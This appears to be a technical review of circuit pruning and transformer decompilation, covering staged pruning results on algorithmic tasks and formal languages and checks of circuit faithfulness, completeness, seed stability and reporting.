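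Across all successfully decompiled models, average match accuracy was 93% after stage 1, 93% after stage 2 and 95% after stage 3. These figures suggest that unfolding a circuit and pruning it further does little harm. They don't show what stage 1 had already lost, and they exclude the models for which the method found no acceptable program.

The programs were also fairly stable across runs with different penalties. For 17 of 21 models, every run with a match accuracy above 90% gave a graph that contained the selected one or was contained in it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because later runs continued from a few stage 1 circuits, and runs that start from the same circuit can't differ on the edges that stage 1 removed.

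Huang and colleagues don't compare staged pruning with pruning a fully unfolded program. They acknowledge that the method may miss a short program that the model implements, for example when a layer normalisation can't be made linear or an MLP can't be split. Removing part of the program in an early stage would also cause a miss, and the result wouldn't show which of the three causes was responsible.

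The comparison would be feasible on small models. A two-layer model with four heads per layer unfolds into 2,016 lines even with split MLPs, so putting a gate on every line would take far fewer gates than the 32,491 that Li and Janson trained on GPT-2 small. One could train these gates and see whether the resulting program is shorter than the staged one, or more accurate at the same length. Both versions should use the same linear factors, to separate the effect of the early cuts from that of the layer normalisation.

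## What staged pruning recovered and where it failed

Huang and colleagues tried the method on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and copying, and on 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, for example all strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. For each task and language, they trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, with one, two or four layers and one, two or four heads per layer.

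The model has to write out the answer on algorithmic tasks. On formal languages, it reads a valid string and at each position marks all the tokens that could come next. Huang and colleagues chose this task over classifying strings as valid or invalid because models in early experiments learned shortcuts for spotting the invalid strings.

Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs of at most 50 tokens. They counted a model as generalising if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best, and for some tasks they added others for comparison. They pruned on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program also had to match its model on inputs longer than any in the model's training data. Decompilation succeeded if any program reached a match accuracy of at least 90%.

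### Main results

For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised and the method found an acceptable program. No model generalised on the other three tasks (copying strings with freely repeated tokens, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition), and the method found no acceptable program for them. Of the 31 models and training checkpoints compared, 13 generalised and could be decompiled, while the other 18 did not generalise and could not be decompiled. But ten of those 18 are checkpoints from only two training runs, so the 31 cases are not all independent evidence that the two outcomes go together.

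The results were weaker on the formal languages. Models generalised on 14 of them, and the method decompiled nine of those. It also failed on the three languages where no model generalised, although one model narrowly missed the threshold, scoring 88.3% on the longest inputs.

Three of the nine successes are very easy. For strings of only 1s, the program is a single line with a constant bias. For two other languages, each program is a table of which tokens may follow the current one. None of these programs moves information between positions. Without them, the method decompiled six of 11 languages.

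Pruning drastically shortened most programs. The table gives some examples. The initial counts are calculated from the paper's formula, except those for the two most-frequent-character models. All the initial counts assume split MLPs.

| Task | Layers × heads | Lines before | Lines after | Final match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 1 × 4 | 56 | 3 | 99% |
| Most frequent character | 4 × 4 | 16,201,616 | 3 | 100% |
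| Sorting | 1 × 1 | 20 | 5 | 90% |
| Copying without repeated tokens | 2 × 1 | 132 | 7 | 94% |
| Copying backwards | 4 × 1 | 18,500 | 9 | 98% |
| Brackets, depth at most 4 | 1 × 2 | 32 | 4 | 99% |
| Brackets, depth at most 12 | 4 × 2 | 389,096 | 14 | 99% |

The final program's length depends much more on the task than on the model's size, as the two equivalent programs for the most frequent character show.

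### Finding the most frequent character

Suppose the input is "o b r o", with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the model should output "o". The program works as follows:

| Line | Operation | Result at the separator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aggregate `token` with no select | o: 0.33; b, r and the two markers: 0.17 each |
| 2 | Project these shares onto the vocabulary, ignoring markers | o: 3,333; b and r: 1,667 each |
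| 3 | Apply a softmax | o, with a probability of almost 1 |

Pruning removed every select, so all attention scores are zero and the softmax in line 1 gives each position the same weight. The average is then a histogram of each token's share of the input so far. Line 2 multiplies it by the identity matrix, scaled by 10,000, so the most frequent character gets the highest score. Ignoring the markers prevents a tie on very short inputs. If the string is just "o", the start marker, the "o" and the separator each have a share of one third.

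The program shows why the model generalises. It never uses `pos`, and a histogram works the same way for 150 characters as for 50.

### Copying a string without repeats

Copying takes two rounds of attention. If the string is "1 3 4 2" and the model has already written "1 3" after the separator, the current token is the second 3, and the next one should be 4.

| Line | Operation | Result at the second 3 |
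|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the position just before this one | the second 1 |
| 2 | Aggregate `token` from there, giving a1 | 1 |
| 3 | Select positions whose a1 equals the current token | the 4, because a 3 comes before it |
| 4 | Aggregate `token` from there, giving a2 | 4 |
| 5 | Project a2 onto the vocabulary, ignoring markers | a high score for 4 |
| 6 | Add a constant bias | a small advantage for the end marker |
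| 7 | Add the scores and apply a softmax | 4 |

Lines 1 and 2 run at every position, so each token in the original string carries a record of its predecessor. Line 3 searches these records. The search is reliable only if no token occurs twice, because otherwise several positions could match.

Starting and stopping need special treatment. At the separator, line 3 matches positions whose record is the start marker, which selects the first token of the string. After the model has copied the final 2, the matching position is the separator, since the original 2 comes just before it. Line 5 gives a marker no score, so the bias in line 6 determines the output and the model ends its answer.

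This pattern is called an induction head, and researchers had already found it in language models. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had also proposed it as the way a transformer could copy without repeats. The decompiled program therefore confirms a specific prediction, which is more convincing than an explanation devised afterward.

The final version of this program solves the task on 100% of inputs, and the original model is correct on at least 99% in every length range, so the two should agree on about 99% of inputs. However, the reported match accuracy is 94%. The figures may come from different samples, or one of them may be wrong.

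### How readable the other programs are

The program for brackets of depth four is nearly as simple as the histogram program. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is always one start marker, so dividing by its share turns the other shares into counts. An MLP then allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string if none are.

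The models for depths two and twelve attend unequally to opening and closing brackets, and their programs need extra terms to correct for this. Both programs are longer than the one for depth four, so a higher depth limit doesn't in itself mean a longer program.

Two models can also solve a task equally well with programs that differ in readability. Huang and colleagues decompiled two versions of the model that copies strings with unique pairs of neighbouring tokens. The earlier version, taken after 3,300 training steps, matched the last two tokens with two separate selects and added their scores, whereas the final version relies on the joint three-token variable from its first MLP. Both were almost equally accurate on the longest inputs (99.8% and 99.7%), but the earlier version's program matched its model more closely (99% against 91%).

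Reading the programs often takes manual work. After pruning, Huang and colleagues tried to replace learned matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "key equals query". This succeeded for 34% of selects, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations. For the rest, a person has to inspect heatmaps or sample inputs and outputs. In the sorting program, for instance, the select matrix favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and an MLP picks out the strongest candidate. Neither matches a library operation, though both are fairly clear from the plots.

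These replacements left the average match accuracy at 95%, the same as after the last pruning stage, but two programs ended below the 90% threshold. One of the two counting programs fell from 94% to 86%, and a program that finds the majority bit in three interleaved strings fell from 92% to 80%. The interleaved-strings program has about 20 lines. Another model for the same task gave a seven-line program with 97% match accuracy, so the longer program's complexity came from its particular model and not from the task.

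### Stability across seeds and penalties

To see whether the results depend on random initialisation, Huang and colleagues chose one architecture for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained ten models with different seeds.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Distinct graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
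| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, unique pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, unique tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The copying tasks show more variety than the two simple counting tasks at the top of the table. Seven decompiled models for strings with unique pairs had seven different graphs and gave four different programs. On such a task, a program extracted from one model may describe another less accurately.

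Models with the same graph can have different matrices. Huang and colleagues found that the average correlation between such models' matrices was 1.00 for the majority bit, 0.96 for sorting and 0.94 for copying unique tokens, but only 0.67 for copying backwards.

Changing the sparsity penalty had less effect. For most models, the graphs found at different penalties were nested, and for ten of the 21 models tested, every accepted run produced the published program. But these runs often share an early pruning stage, so training new models with different seeds is the harder test.

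### Where the method failed

Staged pruning failed on five generalising models, all trained on formal languages, because they needed their original layer normalisation. The languages were brackets with a depth of at most three, strings without three 0s in a row, repetitions of "aaaa", repetitions of "abab", and a memory task known as flip-flop. All five models had perfect accuracy at every length tested, but with linear layer normalisation, no pruning run reproduced their outputs often enough.

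This assumption does not appear to be the only obstacle. Huang and colleagues pruned the component graphs of all the failed models with the original layer normalisation in place, and most of the models still needed a large share of their edges to reach 90% match accuracy. Programs extracted from them would have been long even if the translation had been possible.

Two models could do most of their task well before they had a structure that the method could extract, and they developed that structure only very late in training. After 1,400 steps, the model that copies unique tokens had an accuracy of 99.9% on short inputs and 81.0% on the longest ones, but it was not decompilable, whereas the fully trained model was. The model for unique pairs was not decompilable at step 2,200, when its accuracies were 99.2% and 74.2%, but it was at step 3,300.

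In another experiment, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and required the pruned versions to match them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three then became decompilable. For the other three, match accuracy was still close to zero once layer normalisation was linear.

This result affects how to read the main comparison, because the test is harder for models that don't generalise to long inputs, even if they compute something simple on short ones. Most task inputs had lengths spread evenly up to 150, so about two thirds of them were longer than any training input. A model that fails on long inputs may give erratic answers there, and a program has to reproduce those answers to count as a match. Huang and colleagues reply that a program for short inputs would not explain why a model fails on long ones. That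 is a good reason to require matching at all lengths, but the comparison is still biased against models that don't generalise.

### Are generalising models the prunable ones?

In a June 2026 summary, Aleksandra Bakalova, one of the paper's two lead authors, writes that models that do not generalise to longer inputs "cannot be decompiled". This was not always true in the seed experiment. Huang and colleagues decompiled two models for the interleaved task, though none of the ten generalised, and nine models for copying backwards, of which at most eight generalised. Nor could every model that generalised be decompiled. All ten models for unique pairs generalised, but only seven were decompilable.

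In total, 56 of the 80 models generalised and 56 were decompilable, but the published counts imply that at least six models did one without the other. The number could be as high as 16, because equal counts on a task, such as seven for each outcome on copying unique tokens, may not refer to the same models.

| | Generalising models decompiled | Other models decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| If the outcomes overlap as much as possible | 53 of 56 | 3 of 24 |
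| If they overlap as little as possible | 48 of 56 | 8 of 24 |

Generalisation and decompilability are clearly associated even in the least favourable case, but some of the association reflects differences between tasks. On three tasks, all ten models generalised and were decompilable. These tasks account for 30 of the successes but don't show what happens when a model for the same task fails to generalise. The three tasks where only some seeds generalised are more informative.

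The 90% thresholds also turn gradual differences into yes-or-no outcomes. The two decompiled models for the interleaved task may have only narrowly missed the generalisation threshold, since a model with the same architecture reached 91.7% in the main comparison. A plot of accuracy on long inputs against the size of the smallest acceptable program would show the relationship better than two counts.

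### What a failure means

Huang and colleagues regard the failures on non-generalising models as a finding about transformers. They think such a model probably relies on many entangled heuristics, so there is no short program to extract. They also argue that the linear layer norm assumption is only a minor limitation, because it tends to hold for the models that should, according to theory, contain short programs.

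Flip-flop best supports this reading. This language requires a model to remember the most recent value written to memory while ignoring other symbols. Theoretical work had shown that C-RASP, the programming language used to predict length generalisation, can't express Flip-flop. The model's perfect score may overstate how well it generalises, because Huang and colleagues tested longer inputs but not the especially difficult ones that earlier work had designed for this task.

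The method decompiled models for bracket languages of depths two, four and twelve but failed at depth three, even though changing one threshold in the depth-four program would give a correct solution. The depth-three model may have learned a different solution, or it may implement a similar short program in a way that depends on layer normalisation. In the second case, the method missed a simple algorithm that the model was using. The method also decompiled a model for repetitions of "aa" but not for repetitions of "aaaa", which raises the same question.

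The three models on which pruning failed for unique pairs had the same architecture and task as the seven on which it succeeded, and all ten generalised. Those three may have learned something much more complicated, but the pruning failures alone can't establish this.

A successful decompilation is strong evidence that the model contains a short program, because anyone can run the program and compare its output with the model's. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model contains no such program, and to interpret it, researchers would need to know how often the method misses a program in models known to contain one.

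Compiled transformers would allow such a test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a dataset of 86 RASP programs with compiled models, and a way to translate compiled models into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models. Running the staged method on the translated models would estimate how many known programs it misses. One could also fine-tune the failed bracket model until it works with linear layer normalisation, then see whether a short program appears. If one did, it would show that a simple solution is close to what the model learned, though fine-tuning might also change the mechanism.

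### Language models

Huang and colleagues leave language models to future work. They think a simple program is unlikely to describe an entire language model, which has to learn grammar, facts and many kinds of tasks. Extracting a program for a single ability is a more realistic aim. Induction heads in language models resemble the copying program closely enough to make this plausible.

Several conditions that made the small models tractable would no longer hold for larger ones. The small models had at most four layers, and each learned one precisely defined task, so it was easy to generate inputs of any length and score every answer. The method is also designed for models that give each position its own embedding, as GPT-2 does, but most newer language models encode position differently.

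Larger models may also produce variables that are hard to read. In the published programs, the variables refer to tokens, positions or combinations of them. But if an unexplained MLP feeds an attention head that feeds another MLP, the variable between them may have only the model's internal dimensions, which have no individual meanings. Pruning could then leave a short program whose lines still need explaining. Huang and colleagues never encountered such variables in their experiments but acknowledge that they can occur.

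## Checking whether a pruned graph explains the model

A pruning run returns a graph whether or not it has found a mechanism. The training loss shows only that the graph's outputs were close to the model's on average, for the inputs used in pruning. Further checks range from a few forward passes to repeating the whole search, so it makes sense to run the ones that need the least compute first and stop if the graph fails.

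### New inputs and individual predictions

The first check is to measure the divergence on prompts that weren't used in pruning. This detects gates and replacement constants that overfit the pruning set. For IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned on 200 prompts, kept another 200 for validation and tested on 36,084. They chose the prompts at random, so the test prompts presumably use the same 30 sentence templates as the pruning prompts. Holding out entire templates would be a harder test, and a better one if the goal is to explain the task in general.

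The next step is to look at individual prompts, because an average can hide a group of inputs on which the circuit fails. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 held-out IOI prompts mention a third person, and the model gives its preferred name a probability of 0.9 on every prompt.

| Invented circuit | Divergence on 980 ordinary prompts | Divergence on 20 prompts with a third name | Average divergence | Same top answer as the model |
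|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Second | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.05 | 98% |

Both circuits have the same average divergence. The first must agree with the model on every prompt, because changing an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 takes a divergence of at least 0.37 nats. The second picks the wrong name on all 20 unusual prompts, but its overall agreement of 98% and its 95th-percentile divergence of 0.01 still look good. Only the 0% agreement on those 20 prompts shows that the circuit lacks whatever the model uses to handle a third name.

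*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2024 work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the manually identified IOI circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Average scores can also make a very small circuit look better than it is. Bhaskar and colleagues published a drawing of a 99.79% sparse circuit for gendered pronouns. It favours the correct pronoun by 0.97 logits on average, but makes the same prediction as the model on only 64% of prompts. They say they drew this one because their better circuits had too many edges to plot.

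Agreement on the top answer is too crude a measure for tasks with many acceptable answers. For a task about war dates, Bhaskar and colleagues compare how the model and the circuit rank all 100 two-digit endings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The usual score for this task is the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones, and they point out that a circuit could do well on it by always predicting 99. Their alternative compares only the ten years after the starting year with the ten before it, so a circuit has to place the cutoff correctly to score well.

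### Random circuits and random weights

A good score means little if almost any circuit of the same size would get it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit scored higher than all 100. This is a weak test because the random edges didn't have to connect the input to the output.

A harder control adds random edges to a core that already partly works. The paper's core was the set of edges that appeared in its circuits for every token frequency. Adding the edges that pruning found for just one frequency raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 to 3 points. If the method trains replacement constants, the random circuits need trained constants too, as in Li and Janson's comparison.

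The other control is to prune a model with randomised weights, as Conmy and colleagues did with ACDC. Choosing among thousands of edges is a kind of training, so a flexible enough search might produce the behaviour from parts that didn't perform it in the original model. A model with random weights hasn't learned the task, so it contains no mechanism to find. If pruning it still produces a small circuit that does the task well, finding such a circuit in the trained model is weak evidence of a mechanism.

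Pruning a model with random weights is a more informative test if the gates are trained to produce the correct answers, or the trained model's outputs, and we measure how close they get. The random model's own output is a weak target because it may be nearly the same on every prompt, in which case a tiny circuit could match it with low divergence. The test would be especially useful for optimal ablation, where the trained constants may repair a circuit.

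### An edge's effect in the model and in the circuit

A circuit can match the model's outputs while relying on its edges in different proportions. Bhaskar and colleagues tested for this by removing each edge e of a circuit C twice, once from the full model M and once from the circuit, and comparing

KL( M ‖ M without e ) and KL( M ‖ C without e )

In tests on four circuits in GPT-2 small, with sparsities from 96.4% to 98.8%, edges with a large effect in the model also had a large effect in the circuit, and the relation was almost linear. This is good evidence that the circuits depend on the same main connections as the model.

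Some edges had no effect in the model but a small effect in the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that pruning may have missed backup components. Similarly, in the earlier example with redundant edges, removing A did far more damage once B was gone. The discrepancies in the four circuits were much smaller than the effects of the important edges, so there is no sign that pruning removed the backup for an important edge.

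As defined, the second quantity includes the divergence the circuit already had with all its edges in place. Subtracting KL(M ‖ C) leaves the change due to the edge. The test also covers only edges inside the circuit, so it can show that a backup is probably missing but can't locate it. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any insight from a circuit against the full model. They warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computation.

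### Sufficiency and completeness

A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else ablated, and complete if it contains every part that contributes. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model, because the two should still behave alike if the circuit is complete. There are too many subsets to try them all, so a common alternative is to remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

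Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain how a circuit can pass one test and fail the other. They distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs, called AND, OR and ADDER, and build each into a tiny transformer with two heads. Both heads output 1 for AND and OR, while for ADDER one outputs 1 and the other 1.5.

| Structure | Function of the sum x | Both heads present | One head present | Neither present |
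|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

A researcher can look for important heads by noising or denoising, which start from opposite ends of this table. Noising starts with the working model and removes one signal at a time. Under AND, removing either head lowers the result from 1 to 0, so both look important. Under OR, removing either head changes nothing, so neither looks important. Denoising starts with a corrupted run and restores one original signal at a time. Restoring either OR head raises the result from 0 to 1, so both look important, while restoring a single AND head has no effect. ADDER heads look important under both methods.

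The pruning methods covered so far all work by removal. Chen and colleagues ran three of them on the tiny transformers in both directions:

| Method | AND, removing | OR, removing | AND, restoring | OR, restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | both heads | one head | one head | both heads |
| Edge attribution patching | both heads | neither | neither | both heads |
| Edge Pruning | both heads | one head | one head | both heads |

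All three found both ADDER heads in either direction. Conmy and colleagues' two-head example uses the same OR function, and there ACDC also kept one head, while a gradient-based ranking found neither. In Edge Pruning, the starting values of the gates determine which OR head the method keeps.

The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR. Removing that circuit from the model leaves the other OR edges in place, so part of the behaviour survives. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR edge but only one edge from each AND. A sparsity penalty on its own favours the smallest faithful circuit, so training the gates harder or longer won't make the circuit complete.

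#### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues propose running both procedures and combining the results. For ACDC, they add the two changes in divergence and compare the sum with the threshold. For edge attribution patching, they add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they train two sets of gates separately and average them, because training on both goals at once could make the gradients interfere.

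The tests covered combined circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on indirect object identification (IOI), war dates and a task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". Removing a combined circuit from GPT-2 small damaged its performance more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, which misses OR edges entirely. When only the circuit was kept, combined circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning were about as faithful as ordinary ones. Circuits found only by restoring signals were clearly less faithful.

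They also label an edge AND if they find it only by removing edges, OR if they find it only by restoring them, and ADDER if they find it both ways. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

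However, the sorting rule mislabels some edges. According to Chen and colleagues, ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one edge of each OR when removing edges. Restoring edges also finds that edge, so the rule labels it ADDER. The rule also labels one edge of each AND as ADDER, for the same kind of reason. The labels also depend on the two circuits having about the same number of edges. Otherwise, ADDER edges that appear only in the larger circuit because of its size get the wrong label.

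The circuits for IOI fit the idea that OR edges are backups. The edges into an OR receiver nearly always came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. AND receivers mostly combined heads with different functions.

#### Does redundancy explain the differences between seeds?

If the choice between interchangeable edges is arbitrary, including all of them should make circuits more stable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different seeds and, for each pair, counted the edges that appear in only one of the two circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method lowered this count by about 22 for ACDC, 5 for edge attribution patching and 90 for Edge Pruning.

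The reduction for Edge Pruning is modest compared with the variation that Bhaskar and colleagues found across 12 seeds. At a typical overlap of 0.6, two circuits of 1,000 edges would differ in 500 edges, so a reduction of 90 would remove less than a fifth of the differences. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different settings. Averaging two sets of gates should also reduce random variation, whatever they were trained on. A fairer control would average two sets both trained by removal.

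Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical, since the combined circuits are no more faithful than ordinary ones. Real components also respond gradually, so few will fit any of the three types exactly. In practice, it helps to remove a pruned graph from the model and measure how well the rest does the task. If the model still does the task, at least one other route exists.

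### Repeating the search on new samples

A circuit may also depend on which prompts were in the pruning set. The 75 copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* can be used to test this. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The words came from four frequency bands in the models' training data, plus a mixed control, with three independent samples for each.

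In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a condition appeared in all three of its circuits, compared with 68–73% in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, shared edges made up 36.6% of all edges in a pair of circuits from different bands and 38.5% in a pair from the same band. With a single run for each band, a researcher could easily have mistaken sampling noise for a difference in mechanism.

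The circuits nevertheless worked about as well on each other's data as on their own. On another sample from the same band, a circuit's accuracy averaged between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on its own sample, depending on the model. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the edges specific to one band to the shared core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others.

Removing any of the 75 circuits from its model reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. This suggests that each circuit is necessary as a whole, including the core it shares with the others, but it doesn't show that every edge in the circuit is necessary.

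#### Comparing circuits at a coarser level

Many studies evaluate a circuit by its components instead of its edges. If pruning keeps at least one edge leaving a head, this source-level evaluation restores all the head's other outgoing edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* evaluated the edges common to all five conditions both ways. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12 with only these edges intact and about 0.97 at source level. The difference was smaller in the other models, down to 0.22 in the smallest model.

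When circuits are compared by component rather than by edge, an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect, and the differences between circuits largely disappear. Comparing components is still reasonable when the claim is only that the right heads were found, but interpreting particular edges requires testing those edges alone.

#### Would the test notice a real difference?

Finding that circuits are interchangeable means little if the method would give that result even when they are not. The paper therefore tests the method on small transformers trained on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model copies a word from the prompt. Under the other, it looks up a query word's partner in a memorised table and ignores everything else after the first token.

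Of ten models trained with different seeds, seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the table rule, and ablating MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the model. Pruning detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also worked on each other's samples, while the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

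This control makes the word-frequency result much more convincing, as does a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement with broadly similar results. However, ACDC keeps or removes an edge for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and their circuits would still look interchangeable. The paper also leaves trained gates to future work. For trained gates, the 12 seeds of Bhaskar and colleagues show variation from random initialisation, but not from the choice of prompts.

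The paper recommends doing at least three runs on separate samples, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges found in most runs. This takes a lot of compute, since the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. If there isn't enough compute for several runs, it is safer to interpret the circuit's general structure than any single edge.

### When several explanations fit

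More data and seeds can remove noise, but they can't show which of several equally good explanations is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria identify only one explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and kept the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation.

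*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms matched the same internal states, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

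These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a richer task might rule out more candidates. The Pythia results suggest the problem persists at larger scales, at least for circuits, but they don't show why. The model may contain several independent routes, or one mechanism surrounded by dispensable edges that pruning keeps or drops more or less at random. According to the paper, distinguishing these possibilities would take targeted ablations of several circuits.

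A pruned graph can therefore support only the claim that it is one sufficient account of the behaviour. A stronger claim needs evidence beyond matching outputs, such as when Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to correctly predict a mistake.

### How trained masks compare on MIB

A method's record on other tasks also affects how much to trust its graph. On the language-model tasks in *MIB*, uniform gradient sampling (UGS) had no consistent advantage over attribution scores. The benchmark also includes InterpBench, where the correct circuit is known. UGS scored 0.74 there, meaning it ranked an edge from the correct circuit above an edge outside it 74% of the time.

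According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the two best attribution methods in *MIB* are edge attribution patching with matching prompts and the version of integrated gradients that interpolates the model's input. *MIB* has no UGS scores for the larger models, so it can't show how trained masks generally rank against these methods.

A method that ranks high on the benchmark can still find poor circuits on a new task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested integrated gradients on the word-copying task and found that, in the four larger Pythia models, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. Integrated gradients needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half the model's accuracy.

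*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies were particularly effective in a competition based on *MIB*. One was to combine the results of several methods, and the other was to filter out components whose contribution was unstable. Their success is consistent with the evidence that a single run contains many accidental edges.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a pruned graph from its divergence alone, because nearly every choice in the procedure affects that number. The last column uses invented values to show how a report might fill in each item.

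| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Templates, lengths, how the prompts were split, and any filtering | IOI, 30 templates; 24 for pruning, 6 for testing |
| Replacement value | The type of ablation, and whether the final test used the same one | One trained constant per sender; also tested with means |
| λ | The value chosen, the range tried and the reason for the choice | 0.001, from eight values; smallest circuit with 95% agreement |
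| Edge count | The number kept, the total, and how the graph counts edges | 410 of 32,491, with separate queries, keys and values |
| Divergence | The average and the spread, on held-out prompts with hard gates | Average 0.18 nats, 99th percentile 1.1 |
| Agreement | The share of matching predictions, overall and for the worst group | 96% overall, 88% on the worst template |
| Seeds | The number of runs, whether each had new prompts, and how many edges recur | Five runs, new prompts each time; 260 edges in at least three |

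If the penalty enforced a target sparsity, as in Edge Pruning, instead of using a fixed λ, the report should give the target and its schedule. It should also specify whether the evaluation kept only the selected edges or every edge leaving a selected component.

The model's performance with the circuit removed is also worth reporting. If the hypothetical circuit has 96% agreement but GPT-2 small still solves 70% of the prompts without it, the circuit's 410 edges are sufficient for most of the behaviour, but the model can also produce much of it another way.
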